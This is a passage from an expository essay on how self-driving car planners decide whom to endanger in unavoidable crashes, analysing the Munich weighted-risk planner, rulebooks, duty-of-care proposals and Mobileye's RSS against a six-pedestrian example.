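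Minimising injury saves 55 more lives than choosing at random, but it doubles deaths among riders who took the precaution of wearing a helmet. Software that ignored helmets would give roughly the figures in the first row. Whether saving 55 lives justifies the unfairness is an open question, and one that is easy to miss when looking at one crash at a time.

Lin compares such crash software to a military system for selecting targets. Liu thinks this goes too far, because targeting means deliberately attacking a victim identified in advance, whereas the car must choose under severe limits and its code only makes some outcomes more likely than others. But a group can bear an unfair share of the risk without anyone targeting it. The helmet rule was written to reduce deaths, and its programmers could easily have foreseen the side effect of burdening careful riders.

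### Ranked rules burden groups too

A defender of injury minimisation can reply that any rule, once it runs in every car, will favour some people over others. In the helmet case, for example, a rule that ranks road users by vulnerability would also spare the rider without a helmet and hit the one wearing one. Despite the criticism of minimising harm, Goodall recommends that early crash software protect vulnerable road users first.

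Another ranked rule puts the car's occupants first, and Liu counts it as a form of structural discrimination. It shifts risk to pedestrians, who have no say in how the cars behave. Lin observes that this rule favours hitting the lightest object available, which could mean hitting a child rather than an adult.

Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, adds an argument about wealth. Self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, so for some years richer people will ride in them while poorer people drive ordinary vehicles. If the new cars always protect their own occupants, poorer people will suffer more of the injuries in collisions between the two kinds of vehicle. In one of Berkey's examples, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has swerved into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. A car programmed to put its occupant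 first would keep going, and the bus would probably go over the cliff, with about 28 expected deaths. If the car drove into the rock face instead, its one occupant would have about a 10 percent risk of dying.

This is an argument against one ranking, and people who favour the lane rule or safe spaces needn't accept that ranking. Their rules don't refer to wealth, helmets or age. People also have some control over how long they spend in the road, but none over their age or sex, which affect their chance of surviving a crash.

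But these rules also disadvantage people who have to be in the road more than others, including road workers, people who live on streets without pavements, and children who haven't yet learned to judge traffic. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, Moura warns that self-driving cars could perpetuate existing discrimination, and considers bias in how they detect pedestrians. The lane rule could disadvantage disabled people even if detection were perfect. A wheelchair user who finds no dropped kerb may have to travel along the road, where a car that always stays in its lane would give them less protection than it gives someone who can step up onto the pavement.

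Hölzer, who wants braking to be the default, warns that a fall in the total number of crashes can hide a shift of risk from people in cars to people outside them. The lane rule is worth checking for similar shifts. Before adopting any rule, engineers could run it through a large set of simulated emergencies and record who is injured as well as how many injuries there are. The results wouldn't show which burdens are fair, but they would make it harder to adopt a rule without noticing that it shifts risk onto wheelchair users or careful motorcyclists.

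## The Munich planner: a weighted sum of five principles

A widely discussed planner from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) combines several ideas of fairness and trades them off against total harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the preprint of a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The planner follows five principles. It should keep the average risk low, spread risk equally, protect whoever would be hurt worst, give less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, and keep risk below an acceptable maximum. The maximum is a threshold, and the other four principles are terms in a weighted sum.

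### From sampled paths to a choice

The planner goes through four steps and starts again every tenth of a second:

1. It samples many possible paths and estimates the risk to every road user on each.
2. It sorts the paths into four validity levels. The checks include whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path avoids a collision and whether its risk stays below the maximum.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
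4. The car follows the path with the lowest cost.

The maximum acceptable risk mostly affects everyday driving. Geisslinger's (2024) dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a maximum, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving so slowly outweighs the risk. With a maximum of 10⁻⁷, it stays behind the scooter.

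The cost normally includes comfort and progress as well as risk. If no path passes the checks, the planner counts only risk. In the six-pedestrian case, the risks of braking and swerving both far exceed any plausible maximum, so the risk cost alone determines whom the car hits.

### Estimating harm

The planner defines each person's risk as their expected harm. A neural network predicts a spread of possible positions for each road user, and the planner finds the probability of a collision by adding up the part of that spread that the car's outline would cover. It calculates the risk at each moment along the path and uses the highest value for that person.

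Harm is the probability of an injury of level 3 or above on a standard medical scale that runs from 0 to 6. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from American crash records. For a collision between road users A and B, the harm to A is

*Δv = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)*

*H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c₂))*

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The constants come from the crash records, and *c₂* depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. One set of constants applies to people in vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists.

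*Δv* is the sudden change in A's speed, which is much larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 32 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by 1.5 km/h.

The model deliberately leaves out age and sex. It also doesn't include whether a motorcyclist wears a helmet, so the planner won't steer towards a rider because they are wearing one. Geisslinger also removed a bias in the records that made impacts on the driver's side look worse than those on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often.

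### The four terms

Let *R₁* to *Rₙ* be the risks to the *n* road users whom the planner considers. The *Bayes* cost is their average:

*Bayes = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n*

With this term alone, the planner would minimise injury. The *equality* cost is the average difference between two people's risks:

*Equality = sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / (n × (n − 1) / 2)*

The *maximin* cost considers only the worst injury that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. Its exponent *γ* is at least 1 and brings the cost into a similar range to the others:

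*Maximin = (largest H)^γ*

The *responsibility* cost is a deduction. Each person has a value *r*, from 0 for no responsibility to just under 1:

*Responsibility = (r₁ × R₁ + r₂ × R₂ + … + rₙ × Rₙ) / n*

The planner then adds up the terms, with a weight *w* for each of the first three:

*Risk cost = w(B) × Bayes + w(E) × Equality + w(M) × Maximin − w(B) × Responsibility*

The preprint's formula repeats the Bayes cost where the responsibility cost should be. If the formula were taken literally, the two Bayes terms would cancel out and the planner would ignore average risk. The surrounding text shows that this is a misprint, and Geisslinger's dissertation has the correct term.

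The dissertation also divides the responsibility term by *n*, which the preprint does not. With seven people and no division, increasing the risk to anyone with an *r* above one seventh would lower the Bayes and responsibility part of the score, so the planner could favour steering towards them. With the division, a responsible person's risk counts for less, but its weight never becomes negative.

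Geisslinger gives examples of why no single term is enough. Minimising the Bayes cost alone means choosing a 50 percent chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people. Minimising the equality cost alone is worse, because it means choosing the certainty of the greatest possible harm to two people over a 10 percent chance of a slight injury to one.

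### Seven pedestrians, three terms

In the six-pedestrian case, each of the six has a risk of 0.2 if the car brakes, and the bystander has a risk of 0.4 if it swerves. We assume that the impact is certain, so risk equals harm, and that the car is empty. We also set each of the three weights and the exponent to 1, and leave out responsibility for now.

| Cost | Brake in the lane | Swerve onto the pavement |
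|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1.2 / 7 = 0.171 | 0.4 / 7 = 0.057 |
| Equality | 1.2 / 21 = 0.057 | 2.4 / 21 = 0.114 |
| Maximin | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The car brakes, although swerving would cut the total expected injury by two thirds. Without the maximin term, the car would swerve, because the weighted sum would be lower for swerving (0.17) than for braking (0.23).

The planner protects the bystander because the car would hit that person at a higher speed. The pavement does not affect the calculation, so the planner would do the same for someone standing in the next lane. If the bystander's risk were also 0.2, swerving would have a cost of only 0.29 and the car would drive onto the pavement. The two manoeuvres have equal costs when the bystander's risk is 0.3, which on Monfort and Mueller's curve means an impact at between 38 and 39 km/h.

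A complete car might still rule out the pavement at an earlier stage. In Geisslinger's simulations, the car could collide with the edge of the road. A validity check that treated kerbs as such an edge would put the swerve in a lower level, ruling it out whenever a better level was available. That would be a separate rule about places, which the four terms don't contain.

Because the Bayes cost is an average, it can never count against braking by more than 0.2, however many people are in the lane. The maximin term favours braking by 0.2, and the equality term adds a little more. With equal weights, the car would therefore brake into six hundred people to spare one. The simple weighted sum of total harm and a pavement penalty stopped favouring braking once there were enough people in the lane, but this sum favours braking for any number.

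The maximin term also handles small probabilities badly. Suppose the swerving car had only a 1 percent chance of hitting the bystander, but the harm would be 0.45 if it did. The total for swerving would still be 0.45, nearly all of it from the maximin term, and the total for braking would be 0.43, so the car would brake and hit six people for certain to avoid a 1 percent chance of hitting one. Geisslinger mentions this kind of problem as a known criticism and relies on the other terms to correct it, but they don't correct it here.

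### Discounting responsible people

The responsibility term adds a milder version of Kauppinen's idea to the formula. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach both physically and legally. If a predicted collision lies outside a road user's area, the planner treats that road user as responsible. It would discount the risk to pedestrians who step out against a red light, but not to those crossing on green. Motor vehicles always carry a small responsibility because of their mass, and a vehicle that runs into another from behind is responsible for the collision.

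Geisslinger also treats protecting bystanders as a matter of responsibility. A bystander on the pavement has done nothing to create the danger, so their risk counts in full.

If the planner uses only the Bayes term and applies the same discount *r* to each of the six, the arithmetic is the same as when the six were blameless with probability *c*. The car brakes only if the discount exceeds two thirds, and otherwise it swerves. In the full sum, the discount has less influence because it reduces only the Bayes term. If the bystander's risk is 0.2, the car would swerve without a discount, and it brakes only if the discount exceeds five sixths.

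Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values of *r* open and accept Kauppinen's point that software can't determine why somebody ran into the road. Geisslinger adds that a car's sensors detect only part of the scene. If another driver swerves to avoid someone the sensors can't detect, the planner may assign responsibility to that driver for a reasonable manoeuvre.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

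Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for comparing planners. They set its weights equal and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the combined planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The standard planner exposed every group to the most risk.

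Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with weights of 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, and adds planners that use one term each. The table gives the harm from all simulated collisions. A harm of 1 corresponds roughly to one serious injury.

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
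| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists and added about half a serious injury among the car's occupants. As in the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, leaving people out of the harm calculation shifted harm onto them.

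The case for combining the principles is weaker. Plain injury minimisation did about as well as the combined planner for every group and had the lowest total harm. The maximin planner, which is meant to protect the worst-off, did more than five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the equality planner. A likely reason is that it ignores probability, so it allows probable collisions in order to avoid slightly worse ones that would almost never happen. Yet the maximin term is what makes the car brake in the six-pedestrian case.

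The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect on the total than the choice between the combined and selfish planners. With a maximum of 10⁻⁵, the combined planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00. At a stricter 10⁻⁶, the total rose to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and would run into it if it slowed down.

Other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the self-driving car, so avoiding a collision was always up to the car. Geisslinger left the responsibility term out of the test for that reason. Some of the scenes are also deliberately close to impossible. The winning planners in two phases of a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios solved only 36 and 50 percent of them. The harm figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people would be hurt on real roads, and small differences between planners, such as 14.90 against 15.21, may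 be due to chance.

The simulated car also followed every planned path exactly, and the only uncertainty was where other road users would go. The prediction model can place part of that uncertainty outside the drivable area, which makes collisions on the road look less likely than they are. TUM (2023) announced that researchers would next test the software in street traffic with the research vehicle EDGAR.

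### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights. They want the weights to come from a social consensus, and they allow them to differ between countries and even between individual users.

To show how this could work, Geisslinger ran an online survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Participants answered nine questions about two other people, an arrangement meant to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other unhurt. The second option gave one person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1.

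The average risk is the same in both options, 0.24. The equality cost is 0.48 in the first and 0.08 in the second, while the maximin cost is 0.6 in the first and 1 in the second. Someone who picks the first option must therefore give maximin more weight than equality. Each answer narrows the possible weights, and the survey software looks for the set of weights that best fits all nine answers.

The weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 are averages over 247 participants, of whom 80 percent were men and most were German. The three terms could reproduce all nine answers for about 81 percent of participants, compared with about 7 percent if they had answered at random. This suggests that the terms at least partly describe how people compare risks.

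But participants' individual weights varied widely around these averages, spanning about 85 percentage points for maximin. Geisslinger admits that the average is a compromise participants never agreed to, and suggests asking people in future whether they could accept a given setting.

In the six-pedestrian case, the average weights give a cost of 0.168 for braking and 0.184 for swerving, so the car brakes, though the difference is small. It would swerve if the Bayes weight rose from 0.53 to 0.59 and the increase were taken from the maximin weight. With the average weights, the car brakes when there are up to nine people in the lane and swerves when there are ten.

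The survey can't justify that limit, because every question involved only two people. Nobody had to decide how many people at moderate risk outweigh one at higher risk. No question mentioned pavements or responsibility either.

Some of the moral choices lie outside the weights. With equal weights, the car brakes if the exponent in the maximin term is 1 or 2 and swerves if it is 3, yet Geisslinger sets the exponent empirically, to keep the terms in a similar range. Dividing by the number of road users has an even stranger effect. Under the average weights, the car swerves for ten people. If ten more people are standing at a bus stop, in no danger whatever the car does, the division lowers the Bayes cost but not the maximin cost, and the car brakes into the first ten. It is hard to think of a moral reason why the people at the bus stop should affect the decision.

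Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the debate, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of their context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. In the six-pedestrian case, for example, the Bayes term favours swerving and the other two favour braking. A weighted sum exists to settle such conflicts, so they are not a flaw in themselves, but the outcome depends on numbers whose consequences are very hard to foresee.

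Leaving the weights to owners or manufacturers would make this worse. Geisslinger expects that manufacturers might offer different ethical settings, but Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma gives reason to fear that buyers would then choose selfish ones. A public body could set the weights instead. Few people could say whether the maximin weight should be 0.29 or 0.35, but most can form an opinion on whether a car should brake into ten people. The body would therefore do better to decide first what the car should do in a list of concrete cases, and then check whether any weights produce those decisions.

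### Claims that don't add up

Ethical Valence Theory, an earlier French proposal, avoids some of these problems by not adding up risks to different people. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. A person's claim is stronger if their injury would be worse.

Each person also has a *valence*, a weight that reflects how much protection the public thinks people of that kind should have. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), a later statement of the theory, lists age group, gender and type of road user as possible criteria. Evans and colleagues recognise that ethical and legal rules may forbid most of these, leaving little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

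A *moral profile* then determines how the car combines claims and valences. Under a "risk-averse altruist" profile, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so would put its passenger at severe risk. Under a "threshold egoist" profile, the car protects its passenger unless doing so would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

The theory applies only in emergencies, when every available action would endanger somebody or break a traffic rule. One sample rule is to keep off the pavement, but avoiding harm to people takes precedence over traffic rules, so this rule gives the bystander no special protection.

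If all seven pedestrians have the same valence, the bystander, whose risk is 0.4, has the strongest claim, and the car would presumably brake. If the bystander's risk were 0.2, all seven claims would be equally strong. The theory would then have no obvious reason to prefer saving six people to saving one, whereas the Munich planner would swerve. Evans and colleagues deliberately avoid adding up claims, but in this version of the case that leaves out the number of people at risk on each side, which is the one difference most people would notice.

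The valences raise the same question as the Munich weights, but more uncomfortably. Unlike a weight on equality, which applies to everybody, a valence openly gives one kind of person more protection than another. Evans and colleagues also leave the choice of valences and profiles open.

### Later planners

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a term to the Munich planner that penalises high total risk, and changed its prediction network. In their test of 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suspect the new term had too much weight. Because they changed two things, the test doesn't show which change reduced the total.

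More recent work has moved away from a fixed formula for scoring paths. Li and Okhrin drop the responsibility term and reuse the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a driving program by trial and error. The aim is to make good progress while keeping the sum of the three terms below a limit, so the program can't keep accepting more risk to go faster.

Li and Okhrin tested the program on 75 recorded scenes not used in its training. The version that counted everybody's risk, with the strictest limit, posed an average risk to others of 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a version trained to protect only the car itself and 0.398 for one trained without a risk penalty. The car's own risk was also lowest in the version that counted everybody, at 0.029, compared with 0.041 and 0.082 for the other two. In one scene, the version trained without the penalty squeezed past a cyclist on a narrow road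 with heavy oncoming traffic, while the version that counted everybody stayed behind the cyclist.

These results suggest that a car can protect others without raising its own risk, unlike in the Munich simulations. The evidence is mixed, though, because under the loosest limit the selfish version put itself at less risk. The training also used the true future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, and no real car has that information.

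Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose planner dates from 2026, criticise the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the self-driving car's point of view. They argue that the two parties to a possible collision can face different risks, because one may be hurt more badly or be less able to predict what the other will do. The criticism about injuries seems unfair, since the Munich harm model gives the two parties different values. The point about prediction is a good one, because a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have an exact planned path that the other driver doesn't know.

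Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. In one simulated merge, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. A version that counted only other people's risk had the highest total risk, because it put so much of it on the car.

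## Ranked rules in driving software: rulebooks and the duty of care

Engineers who rank rules have to choose the rules and their order, but they don't need weights like the Munich planner's. Two rankings that both sound cautious can still send the car in opposite directions.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Andrea Censi and colleagues describe how they specified the behaviour of self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a ranked set of rules, each with its own violation score.

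The score should measure how badly the car breaks the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that has to break the limit gets the same score whether it speeds briefly or for a long time. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

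A rulebook needs no fallback for emergencies in which every path ends in a collision, because the car can always compare violation scores and take the least bad path.

The ranking can be partial, so engineers may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. If all the rules are ranked in a single sequence, this gives the lexicographic order. Otherwise, the rulebook may not determine which of two paths is better, and whoever builds the planner can choose.

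For example, a car may have to get past a stopped vehicle. "Don't get stuck" ranks highest, and "stay in lane" and "keep your distance from the obstacle" rank below it, with no order between them. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past inside its lane or cross the line to leave more room. Censi and colleagues' planner squeezed past when they ranked lane keeping above distance and crossed the line when they reversed the order.

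nuTonomy's own software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They think that public debate and regulation, not engineers, should settle the order of the rules on safety and liability.

### Different orders for the six-pedestrian case

One of their tests shows how much the order matters. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) suddenly detects two oncoming vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane. Its braking is limited to 3.5 m/s², so it will hit one of them. The score for a collision is the car's speed at impact.

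When a single rule covered all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

The next table applies several rankings to the six-pedestrian case, where braking has an expected harm of 1.2 and swerving has 0.4. It assumes that the six stepped out without right of way, so the car would be at fault only for hitting the bystander. The scores in brackets are in the same order as the rules.

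| Ranking | Brake | Swerve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people, then keep off the pavement | (1.2, 0) | (0.4, 1) | swerve |
| Keep off the pavement, then harm to people | (0, 1.2) | (1, 0.4) | brake |
| At-fault collisions, then other collisions | (0, 1.2) | (0.4, 0) | brake |
| Harm and pavement, with no order between them | (1.2, 0) | (0.4, 1) | no answer |

A rulebook that ranks harm to people first and keeping off the pavement second is injury minimisation with a tie-break. Scoring kinetic energy instead gives the same result, since six people hit at 32 km/h would absorb about three times as much energy in total as one person hit at 43 km/h.

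If the rulebook ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, the car brakes even with sixty people in the lane. If the six people are crossing on green, the car is at fault whoever it hits, so braking scores 1.2 on the top rule, swerving scores 0.4, and the car swerves.

Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and say the rest of the order is open for discussion. Their order doesn't settle the six-pedestrian case until somebody specifies whether the top rule covers all harm or only harm that would be the car's fault.

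### Turning a ranking into a fast planner

Planning with strictly ranked rules can be slow. A car can keep or break each of *N* rules, which gives 2ᴺ combinations, and a simple planner might have to search for a path for one combination after another. With six rules, that could mean 64 searches for every new plan. The method in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) needs only two searches, however many rules there are.

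They convert the ranking into a single reward in which each rule is worth more than all the lower rules combined. With three rules, the reward is

*R = 8.12 × k₁ + 4.04 × k₂ + 2.01 × k₃ + m*

Here *k* is 1 if the path keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The last term, *m*, is the average margin by which the path keeps or breaks the rules, limited to between about -1 and 1. Keeping the second and third rules earns 6.05 points, which can't make up for the 8.12 lost by breaking the first, even with the best possible margin. The margin affects the choice only between paths that keep the same rules.

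Fixed weights usually can't reproduce a ranking of rules. They can here because each rule counts only as kept or broken, so a violation of a lower rule can't grow large enough to outweigh a higher one.

The planner first compares 7,776 sequences of accelerating, braking and steering, then adjusts the best one in small steps. In simulations, each plan took about a tenth of a second to compute. The car changed lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle, used the shoulder when the next lane was occupied, and stopped when it was moving slowly enough.

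In Veer and colleagues' list for ordinary roads, "no collision" comes first and "do not cross a solid lane line" second. Both paths in the six-pedestrian case break the first rule. If the map marks the edge of the road as a solid line, swerving also breaks the second, so the car stays in its lane.

But how hard the car hits the six also makes no difference to the list, because a collision at any speed counts only as a broken rule. The fifth rule makes this worse by requiring a speed of at least 2 m/s. Once a collision is certain, the list, taken literally, ranks driving on through the group above braking to a standstill, because stopping would break that rule.

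Veer and colleagues didn't encounter this problem because the scenes they tested each had a path that avoided a collision. Adding rules such as "no impact above 30 km/h" and "no impact above 20 km/h" directly below "no collision" might fix it, and would preserve the fast method.

### The Waterloo planner

Engineers at the University of Waterloo designed a planner for unavoidable crashes. According to The Engineer, a trade magazine, its first rule is to avoid collisions with pedestrians. It then uses relative speeds, angles of impact, and differences in mass and vehicle type to find the least serious crash. *RCMS* (2023), a paper on a similar system, describes this step as choosing by a crash severity index. The planner in an earlier Waterloo thesis, *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, also steers the car away from the highest-priority obstacles.

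In the six-pedestrian case, the car cannot avoid hitting at least one pedestrian, so the result depends on how the planner measures severity. If it measures severity by the worst single impact, the car should brake, because swerving would hit the bystander at a higher speed. If it adds up the injuries, the car should swerve.

The Waterloo engineers say they left out ethical questions, such as whether a car should put its own occupants first, and expect carmakers and regulators to answer them. But a rule that puts pedestrians first already answers part of that question. A car that followed it strictly would crash into a truck carrying four passengers to spare one pedestrian.

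### The duty of care

Some engineers base the order of the rules on existing traffic law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) presents a proposal that Chris Gerdes of Stanford University developed with engineers at Ford. The proposal starts from the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other road users. Under the proposal, a self-driving car owes this duty to each person separately and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

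American law often excuses a driver for breaking a traffic rule when this was necessary to avoid a greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues therefore let the car cross a double yellow line to avoid a pedestrian, as long as this endangers nobody else. They count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the software doesn't have to compare injuries.

To make this programmable, they draw three zones around the car. The outermost is for passenger comfort. Inside it is the duty-of-care zone, the smallest distance to other road users that still counts as reasonable care. The innermost is the collision zone, which is little more than the outline of the car plus an allowance for sensor errors. Whoever is about to enter the collision zone is the *imminent hazard*. The planner then tries the following options in order:

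1. Avoid the collision, keep everyone out of the duty-of-care zone and obey the traffic rules.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the traffic rules, but let the imminent hazard into the duty-of-care zone.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking a traffic rule, if the car can soon return to legal driving or reach a safe state.
4. If the collision is unavoidable, brake and steer as effectively as possible to reduce it.

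The car may not bring anyone else into the duty-of-care zone under any of these options.

In the six-pedestrian case, the six are the imminent hazard and the bystander is someone else, so the car brakes in its lane. If the pavement is empty, the car may mount it, which is a clear improvement on a strict lane rule, but it may not have enough time. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) estimates that steering around an obstacle takes at least 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the situation, and the six are 0.72 seconds away.

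Gerdes makes the moral argument in *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a Stanford HAI interview (2023). If a self-driving car always respects its duties, a conflict will usually arise because another road user broke a duty to the car. The car should still do everything physically possible to avoid that person, but "without dragging anybody else into it". Gerdes adds that nobody can reliably predict who would be injured in a crash, and that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

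D'Amato and colleagues call this arrangement a social contract. Gogoll and Müller also appealed to a contract, but they reached the opposite conclusion because they asked what rational people would agree to without knowing their place in a crash. D'Amato and colleagues instead rely on the rules that legislators and courts have made. These rules are familiar, but they were written for human drivers. No law requires a driver to compare six injuries with one in a split second, but that is weak evidence that a programmer shouldn't make the comparison.

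The proposal also cites Thomson's 1985 paper for the principle that rights override total benefit. The paper is doubtful support, since Thomson then thought it permissible for the bystander at the switch to turn the trolley.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, turns the duty of care into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their model responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. No car can guarantee that others won't hit it, so the aim is that the car never causes an accident. RSS formalises five rules:

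1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car at speed *v(R)* and a front car at speed *v(F)*:

*d = v(R) × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v(R) + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v(F)² / (2 × B)*

This covers the worst case that counts as reasonable under the model. The front car brakes at *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.2 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 16 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set such values, because very cautious ones would hold up traffic.

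RSS's rules for pedestrians depend on who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be ready to yield. On some other roads with a pavement, cars have priority and may drive as if a person standing there won't suddenly run out. The car must still brake if somebody steps out while it can stop, but it isn't responsible if they step out too late and it hits them.

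On a road where cars have priority, the six pedestrians step out too late for the car to stop. RSS keeps the car in its lane, because the fifth rule allows an evasive manoeuvre only if the car keeps a safe distance from everyone else, which rules out hitting the bystander.

However, RSS only requires the car to brake at the agreed minimum rate *b* or harder in a dangerous situation. Braking at 4 m/s², it would hit the six at about 42 km/h instead of 32 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, this would raise the expected number of serious injuries from 1.2 to about 2.2. A manufacturer would surely programme harder braking, but the car could meet the RSS standard for responsibility without it. D'Amato and colleagues avoid this gap by requiring the car to do all it can to reduce an unavoidable collision.

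Gerdes makes the more general criticism that RSS doesn't explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, even though the car will still do something when one happens, whether or not anyone has planned its response.

### Small breaches of a high rule

Under a strict ranking, even a tiny breach of a high rule can block a manoeuvre that harms nobody. Suppose the duty-of-care zone extends 1.5 metres to the side of the car, and a swerve would hit nobody but pass 1.4 metres from the bystander. The car may not swerve, so it brakes and hits six people.

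D'Amato and colleagues see part of this problem. They warn that an overly large zone rules out useful evasive manoeuvres, and they criticise the RSS following distance as larger than the law requires. But their central requirement covers objects as well as people. Read literally, it would stop the car from scraping an empty parked van to avoid killing a pedestrian. A sensible version would let the car damage property when a life is at stake.

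The usual remedy is a tolerance like Wongpiromsarn's threshold. Suppose swerving has a 1 percent chance of hitting the bystander, and a hit has a 0.4 probability of causing serious injury. Swerving then has an expected at-fault harm of 0.004, while braking has an expected harm of 1.2. If avoiding at-fault collisions strictly outranks avoiding other collisions, the car brakes. With a tolerance of 0.01, both paths tie on the top rule, so the car swerves to avoid the larger harm.

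A tolerance can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the expected harm is 0.002 to people in the road if the car brakes and 0.009 to the bystander if it swerves. The two options tie on at-fault harm because 0.009 is below the tolerance. If the next rule counts only collisions caused by others, the car swerves, which makes the total expected harm more than four times as high. The tie-break should therefore be total expected harm, including the small risk that the top rule ignored. The car would then brake here and still swerve in the previous example.

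This repair still leaves a sharp boundary. If the bystander's expected harm is 0.011, the car brakes however many people are in the lane. People who want the pavement to be a firm limit will accept that, but they still have to choose the tolerance. Lawlor's view that even a 1 percent chance of death is far too high suggests they won't easily agree on one.

### Gaps and conflicts

A ranking can also leave a choice unresolved. Suppose two motorcyclists suddenly cross in front of the car and it can avoid only one. Under the duty-of-care proposal, both are imminent hazards, neither is an outsider, and all collisions count as equal harm, so the proposal gives no reason to steer towards one or the other.

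Adding "minimise total expected harm" as the lowest rule would settle this. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. The new rule doesn't help when two higher rules conflict and neither is ranked above the other, as with harm and the pavement in the last row of the table. Engineers then have to rank the two rules or merge them into a weighted sum.

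A tie-break by harm also brings back the unfairness to riders with helmets, unless the harm estimate ignores helmets, as the Munich planner's does.

### Emergencies without a wrongdoer

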